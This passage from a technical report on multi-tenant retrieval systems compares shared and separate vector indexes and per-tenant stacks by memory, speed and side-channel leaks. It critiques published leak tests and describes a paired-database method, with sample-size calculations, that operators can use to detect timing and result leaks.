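An index for every combination was less than twice as fast as one for every role, so the extra memory brought little benefit. In the last test, a shared index was about as fast as one index per role, because users could read so much of the collection that filtering removed few candidates.

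Jin and colleagues' separate indexes used 10.1 times the memory of a shared one, and each vector in their collection was accessible to about ten tenants. A software company's customers normally share no documents, so the formula gives 1, and separate indexes need little extra memory beyond the fixed overhead of each index.

Departments of one company fall in between. Suppose ten departments each have 9,000 private chunks, and all of them can read another 10,000 shared chunks. If each department had its own index of everything it can read, the ten indexes would hold 190,000 vectors, 1.9 times the 100,000 distinct chunks. The operator could instead store each chunk only once by putting the shared chunks in an eleventh index that every department searches. In either arrangement, no search would include chunks the user isn't allowed to read.

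The second arrangement saves memory but is slower. In Zhong and colleagues' model, search time grows with the logarithm of the index size. One search of 19,000 vectors takes ln 19,000 ≈ 9.9 units, while separate searches of 9,000 and 10,000 take 9.1 + 9.2 = 18.3. At the same search depth, the separate searches therefore take nearly twice as long, unless they run in parallel.

Another option is to give each role its own graph of links but keep the vectors in one shared table. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, this cut memory use from more than six times that of a single index to about three times, but searches took roughly three times as long.

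*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that MySQL has no built-in row-level security, and that imitating it with views gives a weaker guarantee. Separate tables may be the simpler choice in MySQL.

### A whole stack per tenant

Separate indexes have no effect on leaks that arise earlier, when a shared encoder processes the chunks. Giving each tenant a separate stack also closes those leaks, provided the stack has its own encoder, caches and machines, and the encoder was not trained on other tenants' data.

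None of these studies measured the cost of giving each tenant its own whole stack, but a rough calculation shows why small tenants seldom get one. An encoder with 500 million parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 1 gigabyte of GPU memory. Giving each of 200 tenants its own copy would take 200 gigabytes, and most copies would be idle most of the time.

An operator can close most of the same channels while still sharing one encoder by giving each tenant a separate cache, using rounding scales that don't depend on the batch, and training the encoder only on public text. If each tenant also has its own index, the remaining leaks come mainly from sharing machines, such as slower responses when another tenant is busy.

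### Designs and channels compared

In the table, "experiment" means researchers have demonstrated the channel in a system or component of that kind. "Design" means the answer follows from how the parts work. The first four designs are assumed to share an encoder and its caches without the precautions just described.

| Channel | One index, filter after search | One index, filter during search | Partitions shared by roles | One index per tenant | Whole stack per tenant |
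|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared caches | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Closed (design) |
| Vectors that depend on other tenants | Open with some encoders (design) | Open with some encoders (design) | Open with some encoders (design) | Open with some encoders (design) | Closed (design) |
| Search time | Open (experiment) | Open (design) | Open within a partition (design) | Closed for hidden documents (design); effect of load unknown | Closed (design) |
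| Keyword scores | Open (experiment) | Open if word counts are shared (design) | Open within a partition if word counts are shared (design) | Closed (design) | Closed (design) |
| Missing results | Open (experiment) | Unknown | Open within a partition (design) | Closed (design) | Closed (design) |
| Inversion by a storage reader | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) | Open (experiment) |

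The evidence behind the "experiment" entries varies. The timing experiments used ordinary database columns, not vector search. For missing results, Arceo and Narsing measured the loss of permitted chunks, but nobody used that loss to identify a hidden document. The cache experiments on embedding services date from 2024, and later cache experiments used chat models.

Filtering during the search is marked "unknown" for missing results because the outcome depends on how long the software keeps searching and on whether hidden vectors change which permitted chunks it finds.

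The last row is the same for every design because a vector reveals as much about its text in a private index as in a shared one. Separate storage and credentials limit a theft to one tenant's vectors, but they don't stop a hosting company that can read all the disks.

### What published tests count

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports one of the clearest results in favour of filtering in the database. It compares two systems with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. One kept the vectors and the access information in separate tables and combined them in application code, while the other searched and filtered in a single PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 queries, the leak rate was 0.2% in the first system and zero in the second.

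A rate of 0.2% is two queries. If both systems leaked equally often, both leaks would still occur in the first system a quarter of the time. The leaks came from simulated mistakes in the application's filter, so their number reflects the simulation's setup, not how often real applications fail.

In their survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, Liu and colleagues cite this result as evidence for row-level security in the database engine. However, the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print filters by tenant with an ordinary WHERE condition, which the application has to include in every query. A row-level security policy would apply even if a programmer forgot the condition.

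Counting forbidden documents doesn't test either version of the filter for side channels. In one of Budigi and Sirigiri's speed tests, each query asked for one tenant and one of five categories. If documents were spread evenly, about 1% matched. With pgvector's default of 40 candidates, a search through the vector index would find an average of 0.4 matching documents, although the user asked for five. If PostgreSQL used an ordinary index on the tenant column, it would find all five. The leak rate is zero either way, and the paper doesn't report how many results came back.

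Liu and colleagues' survey suggests that this gap is common. It sorted papers by what they measured rather than what they promised to protect. Twenty-six papers mainly measured whether a system blocked forbidden documents or answers, and 96% of those reported an improvement. Only seven mainly measured whether an attacker could reconstruct documents from sources other than the system's answers, namely inverted embeddings, traces in an index and model weights trained on retrieved text. Those seven did not cover leaks through response times or missing results.

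Only 16 of the 118 papers considered an authorised user as the attacker, and only 11 let the attacker choose new queries based on earlier answers. A co-tenant is an authorised user and can adapt queries in this way. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, which used a filter that blocked only copied phrases, an attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts with one query and 48.3% with three. The experiment concerned the model's answers, but a test with one query per attack could miss a side channel in the same way.

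*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch. Of 64 papers on attacks, 31 aimed at many unknown queries or records, compared with 2 of 56 papers on defences and 1 of 15 on evaluation. Many of those attacks plant false documents instead of stealing real ones, so the counts only partly concern confidentiality.

### Testing with a pair of databases

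An operator can test for side channels directly by comparing two stores that should look identical to a user:

1. Make two copies of the store with the same documents, and add one hidden chunk to the second. For the shipping company, this could be a legal chunk that names Halden Marine.
2. Log in as a finance user and send the same questions to both copies in random order. Some questions should be close to the planted chunk and others far from it.
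3. For each question, record which chunks come back, their order, scores and number, and the response time.
4. Repeat the comparison with freshly built indexes, and with two copies that both lack the planted chunk.

The last step is necessary because many approximate indexes are built with some randomness, so even identical stores can return different results. The planted chunk is responsible only if the copies differ more with it than without it, especially for questions close to it.

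An exact search with a correct filter should return the same chunks and scores from both copies every time, so one repeatable difference is enough to fail the test. Approximate searches and response times need a statistical comparison. If the operator doesn't mind users learning the size of the store, the first copy can contain an unrelated hidden chunk of the same length, so only the content differs.

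Espiritu and Cash checked their composite-index remedy in a similar way, using one database and comparing queries that matched a hidden row with queries that matched nothing. They also inspected PostgreSQL's query plan to confirm that the search stayed within the user's own rows. The plan is worth checking as well as the timings because it can reveal a dependence too small to measure.

Each repetition of a test on a shared encoder cache needs new text, because the first attempt caches the text it uses. The paired test also can't measure what someone with read access to the storage could learn. Measuring that requires trying to invert the vectors.

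### How many repetitions are enough?

Suppose the planted chunk adds δ = 1 millisecond to a search, and response times vary with a standard deviation of σ = 10 milliseconds. After n searches on each copy, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

With 200 searches per copy, this is 1 millisecond, as large as the effect itself. To detect the effect reliably, the operator needs

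n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The test therefore takes 2 × 2.8² × 100 ≈ 1,570 searches per copy, or about 3,140 in total, which is 52 minutes at one search a second. Detecting a difference of 0.1 milliseconds would take 100 times as many searches.

This number is for one question. Testing 100 questions at a 5% false alarm rate would produce about five false alarms. Dividing the rate by 100 raises n to about 3,740, so the full test needs about 748,000 searches, or 21 hours at ten a second.

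Sending each question to both copies at nearly the same time can reduce the number of searches needed, because a slow period then affects both. If the paired response times have a correlation of 0.5, half as many searches are enough.

An attacker may need far fewer repetitions than the formula suggests, because it compares average times and an attacker can use the fastest of several attempts. Under Espiritu and Cash's join policy, four attempts were enough for about 99.9% accuracy on a busy processor. An operator should compare the fastest times as well as the averages.

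If a test with 1,570 searches per copy finds no timing leak, the 95% margin of error is still about 0.7 milliseconds either way, so the operator should report that margin instead of claiming that the leak is zero.
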